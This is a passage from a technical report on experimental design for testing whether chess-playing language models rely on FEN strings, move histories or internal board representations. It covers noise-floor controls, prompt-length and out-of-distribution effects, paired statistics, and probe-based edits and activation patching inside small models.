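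The conflict test is most convincing when one description has no effect at all. If an experimenter changes the history in many ways, with the FEN left alone, and the move probabilities stay within the noise floor, then the model isn't using the history's account of the board while it has a FEN. The history is a backup at most, like the second marksman. (The exception, again, is a model that spots the mismatch and throws the history out for that reason.)

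### What a history reveals about the players

So far we have treated the move history as a second copy of the board. It also shows how well the two players have been playing, which helps a model trained to predict text, because after a string of blunders the most likely next move is another blunder.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models only on game records, without player ratings. A probe on the larger model's internal values still distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the same network with random weights.

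Karvonen also tested whether the model uses this estimate. He averaged the internal values over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and obtained a "skill vector" that he could add to the model or subtract from it. The larger model then played the lowest level of Stockfish:

| Start of the game | Unaltered | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
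| Normal | 69.6% wins | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% wins | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Twenty random moves reduced the win rate by about 53 points. Random openings lead to strange positions, which would hurt any model of this kind. But adding the skill vector restored half of the lost win rate, even though the vector carries no information about where the pieces stand in this game. The vector did very little from a normal start, so it isn't just a general improvement. Karvonen suggests that the model takes the random moves as a sign of weak players and continues the game as such players would.

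If that's right, a bad history can make a model play below its ability even when it represents the position correctly. An experimenter who deleted such a history from a prompt with a FEN might see the moves improve, and could easily conclude that the history had made the model's representation of the board less accurate.

Three projects from 2026 provide further evidence, all using specialized chess models that predict human moves. The evidence is indirect because none of them tests a model on the same position with both a weak history and a strong one.

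Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, gave a network the board with castling and en passant rights, both players' rating bands, and the last 20 moves. Adding the history raised the share of correct predictions by 5.24 percentage points over a version given only the position. Hardly any of that gain can come from information about the board, which the network already had. He attributes it to momentum and habits, because someone who has just blundered thinks differently from someone who is slowly building an advantage. The gain may also arise because people tend to respond to the last move and carry on with their own plans.

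In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect. Their model also received both players' ratings, and adding the seven previous positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%. The gain was largest in games between weak players and shrank steadily as ratings rose. They think the history probably helps by providing information about the player, which is more useful when play is erratic.

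This comparison is harder to interpret because the earlier positions could supply missing facts about the board. Judging by the stated input size, their network gets no castling or en passant fields. But if castling rights explained much of the gain, going back further should have helped more, since the king may have moved long ago. Using 31 previous positions gave the same 55.4%.

Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, trained ten copies of Karvonen's larger model, each on the games of a different grandmaster. On unseen games, nine of the ten copies predicted their own grandmaster's moves more accurately than the other copies did on average, usually by one to four percentage points. So even among elite players, whose choices largely overlap, a game record contains some information about who is playing. The copies learned this in training, though, so the result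 doesn't show that a model can pick it up from one game in a prompt.

A cleaner way to vary strength is to change only the skill category and keep the position fixed. *Playing Dumb* (2026) does this with Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves from a position and the two players' ratings. The equivalent for a language model would be to change the players' ratings in the PGN header.

To test the effect of the moves themselves, an experimenter needs two histories that reach the same board, and one way to get them is to insert a detour. After 1. e4 e5, the players could continue 2. Qg4 Qg5 3. Qd1 Qd8. Black leaves the queen where White can take it for nothing, White doesn't take it, and both queens return to their starting squares. Then 4. Qh5 Nc6 5. Bc4 Nf6 gives the scholar's mate position again, with only the two counters changed. For comparison, 2. Nc3 Nc6 3. Nb1 Nb8 uses the same number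 of moves without a blunder. If a model finds the mate less often after the queen detour than after the knight detour, the difference can't come from the board or the length of the history, since both are the same. It could still come from the exact text of that one sequence, so the test needs many positions and many detours.

The choice of measure also helps separate information about the board from information about the players. Weak players still follow the rules, so the apparent strength of the players should affect the quality of the moves much more than their legality. Karvonen's results fit this: subtracting the skill vector sharply lowered the larger model's win rate, while more than 98% of its moves remained legal. If deleting the history changes the legal-move rate, that is therefore decent evidence about board information, whereas a change in centipawn loss could reflect information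 about the board, the players or both.

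## Controls that separate lost information from other effects

If a model plays a different move after an experimenter deletes the FEN from its prompt, it may have needed the FEN. It might also have played a different move on a second run anyway, or reacted to the shorter prompt, to an instruction that no longer made sense, or to text unlike anything in its training. An experimenter can check each explanation with an extra condition.

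### How often the move changes by itself

A model that samples its moves can give different answers to identical prompts. Suppose it plays one move with probability 0.6, a second with 0.3 and a third with 0.1. Two runs agree only if both produce the same one of the three:

agreement = 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46

The runs therefore differ 54% of the time, which is the noise floor for this position. An experimenter who sampled one move before an edit and one after it would find a flip rate of 54% even if the edit had no effect.

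A real effect can even push the flip rate below the noise floor. Suppose a deletion makes the same model always play the move it previously played most often. A move sampled before the deletion then differs from one sampled after it only 40% of the time. The flip rate has fallen, even though the deletion has shifted the probabilities considerably (the TVD is 0.4). Comparing move frequencies over many runs avoids this problem.

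Most models have a temperature setting, and at zero they always take the most probable token. This removes the sampling, but results can still vary slightly between runs. Kshirsagar's chess model, which always took its top token, played legal moves in 61 of 100 positions in one run and 58 in another. Kshirsagar attributes the difference to small numerical variations in the computation.

In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 tool-use tasks ten times on each of three hosted models at temperature zero. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of 14 models and found that 221 of 4,116 results (5.4%) differed. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no differences, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, about 11% of its results. The noise floor therefore needs to be measured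 separately for each model.

Both studies counted changes between success and failure. A chess model can switch between two good moves without affecting its score, so its moves may vary more than these figures suggest.

Two runs are also too few to distinguish variation in the model's output from a temporary problem with the hosting service, as *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* points out. Similarly, an experimenter who sends all the original prompts on Monday and all the edited ones on Tuesday cannot distinguish the effect of the edits from a change in the service. Sending the prompts in shuffled order avoids this problem.

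### Prompt length

Deleting the history of a long game can shorten a prompt by several hundred tokens. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) suggests that length itself can matter. Across five models tested on mathematics, question answering and coding, performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. Performance still fell when the experimenters replaced the extra text with whitespace or hid it from the model entirely.

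In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) argues that hidden text is not a fair test of length. Small open models had to find a four-digit code in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, such as random words, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96 to 99% of the time. When Liu hid the same filler but still counted its positions, accuracy fell to 48 to 54%. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps that hiding the filler leaves in the numbering of positions, which models never encounter in training.

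Whitespace also lowered accuracy. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace.

The filler in a chess experiment should therefore be ordinary, visible text. The experimenter can replace the history with a passage of about the same number of tokens on an unrelated subject. Comparing this prompt with one where the history is deleted shows the effect of length, because neither contains the history. The effect is probably small in a single chess prompt, which is much shorter than the texts in these studies. It could be larger in ChessArena's blindfold mode, where the whole game is one long conversation.

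Moves from another game match the history in length and format, but they are risky filler. In Liu's shorter texts, accuracy was 97 to 100% when no other statement gave a different code for the same item, and 25 to 52% when at least one did. Statements in the same format about other items made very little difference. A second game might be quite harmful unless the model can tell that it belongs to a different board.

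### Reactions to any change

A model may also change its answer after almost any edit, even one that preserves the meaning. Chen and colleagues tried four harmless edits to their tasks, such as collapsing extra spaces or putting neutral labels around the request. Average scores barely changed, but some individual tasks switched between pass and fail.

Chen and colleagues report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. That ratio is misleading, because it compares the spread of individual results with the spread of averages over 150 tasks, and averages always vary less. Their published figures are detailed enough to work out roughly how many individual results changed in each case:

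| Model | Results that differ between two runs | Results that differ between two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.3% | 3.5% |

For two of the three models, rewording still changed clearly more results than rerunning, so repeat runs alone would set the baseline too low. A neutral edit, such as 2...d6 in the scholar's mate game, gives a better comparison.

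Substituting an unrelated board gives an estimate of the highest flip rate to expect. That rate can be below 100% because the model sometimes gives the same answer, such as Nf3, for two positions with nothing in common. Suppose the flip rate is 54% on reruns, 58% after neutral edits, 66% after decisive edits and 97% with an unrelated board. Decisive edits then raise the flip rate only 8 points above the rate for neutral edits, while an unrelated board raises it 39 points.

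Researchers who edit a model's internal values can use a neutral location as a control in the same way. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) copied internal values at one position in the text and recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence. Copying them at the next position caused about as much disturbance but recovered none, so general disruption can't explain the difference.

### When the instructions change as well

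Removing the board often means rewriting the prompt, and the new wording can hurt the model's play more than the missing board does. The best example comes from xiangqi (Chinese chess), a related game with a different board and pieces. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) introduced XiangqiBench, a benchmark in which a language model must checkmate an engine from one of 119 winning endgames.

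Twelve models played in two settings. In the "Sighted" setting, the harness sent the updated board, its FEN and the legal moves after every move. The model could also request this information or try out a line of moves on a copy of the board. Under "Restricted observation", the model saw the board and FEN once at the start and then had to follow the game from the moves. The average win rate fell from 4.15% to 1.82%.

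The drop may not come only from losing sight of the board, because the two settings also had different instructions. The Sighted prompt described a sharp endgame and asked for a forced mate. The Restricted prompt was written for blindfold play in general and listed the pieces in their standard opening positions, although the first message showed the actual endgame. It also warned that a player who gives check three times in a row loses. The benchmark never applied that rule, and many of the endgames depend on consecutive checks.

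The first moves help separate lost information from other effects, because the models in both settings had just been shown the board. Under Restricted observation, 70.5% of the rejected first moves were legal only from the standard opening position, compared with 2.6% in the Sighted setting. The models had often relied on the instructions instead of the board. GPT-5.5 began with a check in 95.8% of Sighted games but 72.5% of Restricted ones, and the lower rate might be a response to the false warning. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 each forfeited more than 300 of their 357 Restricted games before playing a move.

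Chai and colleagues then ran a more controlled experiment in which every condition used the same prompt, except for the paragraphs describing what the model could see and do. They varied the automatic board updates separately from the commands for requesting the board or the legal moves and for trying out lines. They also fixed a bug that had marked check as "No" in every message of the main experiment.

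The new experiment used 20 positions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21 for GPT-5.5. Each model had won all of its positions at least once in the Sighted setting, and it played each one three times per condition.

| Condition | Gemini: wins | Gemini: moves rejected | GPT-5.5: wins | GPT-5.5: moves rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates and commands | 48.3% | 1.7% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| Updates only | 33.3% | 0.7% | 25.4% | 1.9% |
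| Commands only | 35.0% | 4.0% | 34.9% | 2.0% |
| Neither | 41.7% | 6.9% | 38.1% | 3.6% |
| Original Restricted setting, same positions | 20.0% | | 9.5% | |

Withholding both the updates and the commands lowered Gemini's score by 6.7 points and GPT-5.5's by only 1.6, and both intervals include zero. In the original Restricted setting, the models scored 28.3 and 30.2 points below the full condition, respectively. Most of that drop therefore came from the setting as a whole, including its prompt and feedback, rather than from the withheld board alone. Chai and colleagues corrected the description of the opening, the warning about checks and the faulty check reports together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

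The middle rows are puzzling. Both models dropped about 15 points when only the commands were removed, presumably because they could no longer try out lines, which they did on most turns. But when there were no updates, also removing the commands made no difference. Chai and colleagues don't interpret this, since they had only three games per position.

The missing board had some effect. Without updates or commands, the share of rejected moves rose from 1.7% to 6.9% for Gemini and from 0.3% to 3.6% for GPT-5.5. The models also had little to keep track of, because they had seen the starting position and the forced mates take at most 11 half-moves. Removing the board would probably reduce a model's performance more in a long game, as it did for most of the models in ChessArena.

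In a chess experiment, it's easy to write instructions that stay true in every condition. For example, every prompt can say that the model may receive a FEN, a list of moves, or both.

### Inputs the model has never seen

The edited board description can look strange even when the instructions are consistent. Suppose someone hides the bishop in the scholar's mate position by writing `2?1P3` for the fourth rank. The result is not valid FEN, and the model has probably seen very few strings like it.

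If the model's play collapses when the FEN is garbled, the model was processing the FEN and can't cope with this kind of damage. The collapse doesn't show that the model needed the bishop's location. Kshirsagar's model collapsed when zeros replaced its internal reasoning vectors, although ordinary-looking vectors with no information about the board did no harm. Good play wouldn't show that the location was unnecessary either, since the model might recognize the famous position and fill in the bishop from memory.

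*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The experimenter removes the same information from the training data and retrains the model, so that the reduced inputs are no longer unfamiliar. If performance still drops, the missing information probably mattered.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with the usual reason for using these controls. They argue that when a single trained model changes its output, the cause is clear, because someone replaced part of the input. Asking what would have happened if the input had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training.

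Their own objection is that the output may not reflect what the model has learned. They imagine a classifier trained to judge single words as positive or negative. Someone replaces the word with a mask token that never appeared in training. Because the classifier never learned what the token means, its output depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. People would wrongly take that output as evidence of what the classifier had learned.

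This argument is weaker for a large language model, which was trained on a lot of incomplete and damaged text. Its response to `FEN: [not provided]` probably reflects something it learned about missing information, while its response to a question mark in the middle of a FEN may be more accidental.

Hase and colleagues also showed that the size of a removal effect depends partly on how the experimenter removes the information. They removed random words from the inputs of text classifiers in five ways. Replacing each word with a mask token, or hiding the words from the model's attention, generally did the least harm. Replacing the same words with vectors of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did.

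Hase and colleagues then trained classifiers on a mixture of complete and reduced inputs. This raised accuracy on the reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the methods. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of only 0.7 points. In many cases, removing the most important words now lowered the classifier's confidence by much less, which changed the conclusions about reliance. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs had strongly influenced the original scores.

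Retraining the model without FENs deals with the unfamiliarity of input that lacks them, but reveals little about whether the original model used them. It also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* notes.

Later work found further problems with ROAR. *F-Fidelity* (2024) points out that the pattern of removal can leak information when it depends on the explanation under test. In chess, if the experimenter always removed the piece that decides the game, a retrained model could learn that the gap marks the important square. *F-Fidelity* avoids this by fine-tuning the model on random removals. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias in ROAR's scores, related to how blurry the explanations are.

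*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction for its outputs on incomplete inputs. This often worked better than retraining, provided that different amounts of missing input had separate corrections.

Only the company that owns a hosted model can retrain it from scratch, so a practical control for everyone else is to use replacements that look normal. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used a language model to write altered versions of its test inputs. The altered texts stayed within the range of normal inputs, even for a model without special training for the task. In chess, moving the bishop from c4 to b5 produces an equally ordinary FEN.

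A valid FEN can still be unusual for a model. Hu and colleagues' rotated boards were all legal, yet the models' outputs often described them as impossible. With an open model, the experimenter can measure the probability the model assigns to each edited string, then choose decisive and neutral edits that produce about equally probable strings.

Edits to internal values raise the same issue. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that they often push a model into states it wouldn't normally reach. Some of these departures are harmless, but others can produce the expected output through a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network, nobody knows which successful edits worked for the right reason, so methods for telling them apart can't be tested against known answers.

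### Checking the edit and the reading

An edit meant to be decisive may leave the best move unchanged. Suppose this happens with 30% of the decisive edits, while 10% of the neutral edits change the best move. A player that always found the best move would then change its answer after 70% of the decisive edits and 10% of the neutral ones. Its specific response, the difference between these two rates, would be 60 percentage points instead of 100, purely because of errors in the test.

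An engine check on every edit prevents such errors. Keeping only positions in which the best move is clearly better than the second best also helps. The experimenter should record the engine's version and search settings. XiangqiBench took most of its endgames from an old treatise and checked them with an engine instead of trusting the printed solutions. But Chai and colleagues didn't keep the search settings for each position, so their checks would be difficult to reconstruct exactly.

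The model may also misread the edited board. As with the swapped knights and bishops, researchers can test this by asking a question in a separate conversation, such as what stands on c4. The same kind of question would probably have revealed the confusion about the opening in XiangqiBench. The main result should still cover all positions, because a model is likely to misread the hardest boards most often. Results for the correctly read positions should be reported separately.

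### How many positions

Suppose a model plays legal moves in 90 of 100 positions, both before and after an edit. In 5 positions its move was legal only before the edit, and in another 5 it was legal only afterwards. The difference in the legal-move rate is exactly zero, but there is still a good deal of uncertainty. If b and c are the numbers of positions that changed in each direction, and n is the number of positions:

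standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √10 / 100 = 0.032

95% interval = 0 ± 1.96 × 0.032, or about ±6 points

This result could therefore easily occur even if the edit lowered the legal-move rate by 6 points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 960 positions, if moves changed at the same rate. Kshirsagar found that removing the reasoning vectors had no clear effect with 100 positions but a small, statistically significant one with 1,000.

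Using the same positions in both conditions already narrows the interval, which would be about ±8 points with 100 positions before the edit and a different 100 after it.

McNemar's test is the standard test for paired yes-or-no results like these. It leaves out the positions where nothing changed and measures whether the rest are split more unevenly than coin tosses would be. If 9 positions got worse and 2 got better, the exact p-value is 0.065. With 10 worse and 2 better, it is 0.039, so a single extra position can move the result across the usual threshold of 0.05. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which uses the test to compare models on medical questions, warns that a significant result can rest on a few items.

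The same test can compare flip rates. Each position gets one decisive edit and one neutral edit, and the test uses only the positions where the move flipped after one edit but not the other. Centipawn loss is a numerical measure rather than a yes-or-no result, so it needs a different test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, randomly reverses the sign of each position's difference and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed average.

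Intervals for more complicated measures usually come from the bootstrap. A program draws 100 positions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Whenever it draws a position, the program must include all of that position's conditions and repeat runs. Chai and colleagues did this with their 119 endgames, keeping every model, setting and game attached to its position.

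Repeat runs on the same position are not independent evidence. Gemini won 22.1% of its Sighted games in the main experiment. If its chance of winning had been the same in every position, it would have won at least once in 52.7% of them. It did so in only 38.7%, because its wins were concentrated in certain positions. If repeat runs always agreed, 300 results from 100 positions would contain no more information than 100 results, and an interval that treated them as 300 independent results would be too narrow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

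Testing several conditions raises the risk of a false positive. With six independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 26% chance that at least one will look significant even if no condition has an effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with six tests a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0083. *C2-Faith* (2026) uses this correction in its comparisons of language-model judges.

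Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.02, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while the first two are significant under Holm.

The XiangqiBench experiment includes four tests that remove only the commands or only the updates for each of two models. The smallest p-value Chai and colleagues report for these is 0.013, for removing GPT-5.5's commands, which is just above the threshold of 0.0125 corrected for four tests. The evidence that the commands help is therefore suggestive at best.

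### A minimal design

The design below is for a model that normally receives a FEN and a move history. All prompts use the same instructions, and an engine has checked every edit. With 400 positions, the interval in the earlier example shrinks to about ±3 points. Running the first prompt twice and the others once takes ten requests per position, or 4,000 in total. A model that samples its moves needs more runs of each prompt. The experimenter should choose the main comparisons before seeing results and apply Holm's method to them.

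| Prompt | Compare with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| FEN and history, run twice | Its own second run | The noise floor |
| History only | FEN and history | The cost of losing the FEN when the history is still there |
| FEN and neutral text as long as the history | FEN and history | The cost of losing the history, at equal length |
| FEN only | FEN and neutral text | The effect of prompt length |
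| Last move only | History only | How much comes from guessing or from continuing the last move |
| Neutral edit, in both FEN and history | FEN and history | The reaction to any change of position |
| Decisive edit, in both FEN and history | Neutral edit | The response to a change in the best move |
| Unrelated board, in both FEN and history | Decisive edit | How far the response falls short of the highest flip rate to expect |
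| Question about the edited squares, in a separate conversation | The move after the decisive edit | Whether the model read the new board correctly |

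## Intervening on board information inside the model

Editing the prompt changes the text as well as the information in it. A garbled FEN looks strange, a deleted history shortens the input, and two descriptions that disagree may lead the model to check one against the other. Researchers can avoid these problems by leaving the prompt alone and changing the numbers the model computes from it. This also lets them find the stage of the computation where a piece of information matters, which they can't do by editing the prompt.

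Some edits are only possible inside the model. If a model receives only a list of moves, an experimenter can't remove a bishop from c4 without changing the moves that put it there, which usually changes something else too. The experimenter can instead edit the model's internal values to try to remove only the bishop.

The method requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most of the strongest chess-playing language models. The experiments below use models with at most 14 billion parameters, some with fewer than 100 million.

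### Reading a board and editing it

Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in the input. A series of layers updates these vectors. Each layer adds to a token's vector something computed from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

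To edit the board inside such a model, researchers usually go through these steps:

1. They run the model on thousands of games and save the vectors from one layer, along with the true position at each point.
2. They train a linear probe for each square. It has 13 possible answers: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either side. For each answer c it has a list of weights w(c), and its score is the dot product w(c) · x, where x is the saved vector.
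3. They choose a piece to remove and run the model on a new game.
4. At the chosen layer, they subtract a multiple of that piece's weights from the vector: new x = x − α × w(piece).
5. They let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether the resulting moves are legal on the board without the piece.

In an invented example where "bishop" and "empty" are the only possible answers for the bishop's square, c4, the probe's scores are 6 for a bishop and 1 for an empty square. These scores give the bishop a probability of about 99%. If w(bishop) has length 1 and α is 8, the subtraction lowers the bishop's score from 6 to −2. If the score for an empty square stays at 1, the probability of an empty square rises to about 95%.

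The edit is certain to change the probe's output, but it won't change the model's move if the later layers don't use that part of the vector.

### Karvonen's edits

Karvonen applied this method in 2024 to the small models described earlier, which learned chess by predicting game records one character at a time. A probe on the better of the two, which had 16 layers, classified 99.6% of squares correctly. A probe on the same network with random weights still reached 74.7%, partly because at least half of the squares on a chessboard are always empty.

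In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found the piece the model was about to move, subtracted it from the internal board, and sampled five moves. The game record in the input stayed the same.

| Model | Legal on the edited board, no edit | Legal on the edited board, after the edit | Legal on the original board, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

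The unedited models score about 41% because they usually try to move the piece that is supposed to be missing.

The last column helps to show that the edit did more than discourage the model from moving the missing piece. Discouraging those moves could produce a high score even if the piece remained on the model's internal board, because most other moves would still be legal. For the 16-layer model, however, the two figures after the edit differ by 6.6 percentage points, so at least 6.6% of the sampled moves were legal on the edited board and illegal on the original. These are mostly moves onto the square that the missing piece had occupied. The unedited model played illegal moves only 0.1% of the time, so discouraging moves of one piece cannot account for them.

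Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer model:

| Edited layer | Legal on the edited board | Change from 41.0%, the score without an edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 points |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 points |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 points |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 points |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 points |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 points |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 points |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 points |

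Edits to the first two layers mainly damaged the model, probably because it hadn't yet computed the board. An edit to the last layer made almost no difference, because no later layer could turn the changed board into a different move. The model seems to use its board information mostly around the fifth layer, close to the sixth layer, where the probe was most accurate.

The figures are slightly optimistic, since Karvonen tried various layers and intervention strengths and reported the best results. The edits also had side effects. For example, after he deleted a pawn from c2, the model's representation of the other pawns became less distinct.

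Removing a piece the model was about to move is a good test of whether it has an internal board, but a much weaker test of why it prefers one legal move to another. A closer equivalent of the decisive edits described earlier would be to remove the bishop from c4 in the scholar's mate game and check whether the queen still captures on f7.

### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Davis and colleagues ran a much larger version of the experiment in 2026, with almost 500,000 edits to a 12-layer model. They measured the probability the model gave to moves that were legal on the edited board, instead of sampling moves. The edits raised this probability from 41.0% to 88.8%.

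They also added random vectors of the same length as the edits. The model's top choice stayed the same in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the real edits. The effect of the real edits therefore comes from their direction, which was taken from the probe, rather than from their size.

One example substitutes a different position rather than deleting a piece. After 1. e4 d5, the model assigned a 75.8% probability to moving the e4 pawn, which can capture on d5. The researchers then edited four squares so that Black's pawns stood on d7 and e5, as if Black had replied 1...e5. The e4 pawn has no legal move in that position, and the probability of moving it became negligible, while the probability of moving the d2 pawn was 76%.

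This choice is legal but odd. Most players answer 1...e5 with Nf3, and a model that learned from human games should normally do the same. A stricter test would compare the edited model's probabilities with those it produces when the game really begins 1. e4 e5, because two sets of probabilities can both fall almost entirely on legal moves and still differ widely.

Davis and colleagues compared these edits with edits based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will match one understandable concept. The dictionary in this study had 12,288 features for vectors of 768 numbers. Training a probe on the features, or comparing their average values with and without a given piece, produces a direction for editing the model's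 vectors.

The paper's abstract reports success rates of 88% for the linear probes and 41% for the sparse autoencoders. This makes the second method look about half as good, but it did practically nothing, because 41% is the score with no edit at all. Each method's share of the possible improvement is more informative:

share of possible gain = (score with edit − score without) / (100 − score without)

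This gives 81% for the linear probes and approximately zero for the sparse autoencoders. Karvonen's 16-layer model comes out at 87%, although he counted sampled moves and the two models differ in other ways too. (With over 400,000 edits, even the tiny improvements from the sparse autoencoders were statistically significant, one of them with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸.)

The failure probably isn't evidence against an internal board, since edits based on ordinary probes worked on the same model. The probes that used sparse-autoencoder features were also bad at reading the board. Davis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders learned features that made the vectors easy to rebuild but didn't correspond to pieces and squares. A researcher who had tried only the sparse autoencoders might easily have concluded that the model doesn't use a board.

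The same paper checks whether the model's vectors depend on the position or on the moves that led to it. When different move sequences led to the same position, the vectors were more alike than usual, especially in the deeper layers. This fits the idea that the model converts the move history into a representation of the board. But sequences that reach the same position often share most of their moves, so their vectors would be somewhat alike even if the model didn't represent the board.

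### Does the model use the board that a probe reads?

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess models, using four training methods on each of six collections of games. They found that in most of these models, the board that a probe reads has no causal role in predicting the next token.

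Part of the evidence comes from adversarial games. A program plays White, making only legal moves, and succeeds if the model, playing Black, attempts an illegal one. One version of the program picks the move that makes the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the model chose its moves from that reading, this should provoke many illegal moves.

These are the success rates against models trained on random games with ordinary next-token prediction:

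| Training games | White plays at random | White maximizes the probe's error | White maximizes the probability of an illegal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| 2 million | 85.4% | 77.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 67.3% | 54.1% | 97.2% |

Making the probe wrong about the board was less effective than playing at random. This was also true of all twelve models trained on random games, including those whose training explicitly rewarded a readable board.

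This conflicts less with the successful edits than it seems to, because Balogh and Jelasity attached their probes to the last layer, while the edits worked best in the middle of the network. In Karvonen's 8-layer model, an edit to the last layer barely changed the result. The model computes the next-token probabilities directly from that layer's vector and can't use the vector again when it processes later tokens. A probe may still be able to read the board there only because nothing has erased it.

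The adversarial program also never changes the model's internal values. It looks for positions in which the probe is wrong, but the probe may be wrong about a board that the model represents well enough. Even if the model itself is wrong about a distant pawn, that seldom makes its next move illegal. The result shows that the probe's total error predicts illegal moves poorly in these models, but not that the model ignores its board.

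The two kinds of test also use different positions. Davis's model gave 99.7% of its probability to legal moves in ordinary human games, but it could still fail badly in positions that an adversary has searched for. A model could rely on an internal board in familiar positions and lose track of it in strange ones.

A more direct test would start with an illegal move that would be legal on the board that a middle-layer probe decodes from the model. For example, the model might move a rook through a square that holds a pawn but that the probe reads as empty. An experimenter could add the pawn to the model's internal board and run the model again. If the model no longer makes the illegal move, but still makes it after an equally large random edit, the missing pawn probably caused the mistake.

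For now, the edits are good evidence that some small models trained on human games use an internal representation of the board, but the adversarial study is a good reason not to assume this of every model from which a probe can accurately decode the board.

### Copying values from one position to another

Activation patching doesn't need a probe. It uses two prompts, and the experimenter copies internal values from one run into the other. In the scholar's mate example, the donor prompt could have the bishop on c4 and the receiver prompt could have it on b5:

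1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save the vector at one token after one layer.
2. Run the model on the receiver prompt, and replace the vector at the same place with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the network run, and record the move.
4. Repeat this for other layers and tokens.

If the patched run gives Qxf7, the copied vector was enough to override a prompt in which the bishop stands on b5. In the earliest layers, the relevant information is still at the tokens that describe the board, and it has to reach the token that produces the answer before the last layer. Patching every combination of layer and token shows at which layers the information moves and which tokens hold it along the way.

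A patched vector is more likely than a probe-edited one to have normal values, because the model produced it. But a patch copies everything stored at that place, which may include the bishop's position, an evaluation of f7 as weak, or a move the model has already chosen.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, tried patching on tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 reachable positions. They used a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose language model with 28 layers, that had been trained by reinforcement learning on the best moves. They made 100 pairs of boards. The two boards in each pair had the same player to move and differed only in the location of one of the opponent's pieces, but each had a different single best move.

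Without a patch, the model played the receiver board's best move in 72 cases and the donor board's in 10. When Nagar and Tan copied the donor's vector at the answer position after layer 25, the model played the donor's best move in 66 cases. If the model finds the best move about as often on donor boards as on receiver boards, it would have played the best move in about 72 of the donor runs, so 66 is close to the most that could be expected from the patch.

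The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, and Nagar and Tan conclude that board information becomes decisive in the late layers. But layer 25 is so late that the copied vector may contain little more than the chosen move, and copying a finished decision would produce the same result as copying the board. The model also learned to write out its reasoning before answering. If the patched runs included that text, the move could have been decided well before the answer position.

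The results at the earlier layers don't show that the model ignored the board there, because the patch changed only the vector at the answer position. The tokens describing the board kept the receiver's values, so later layers could read them again and undo the patch. This is the redundancy problem described earlier in the report. Patching the answer position and the board tokens together would avoid it.

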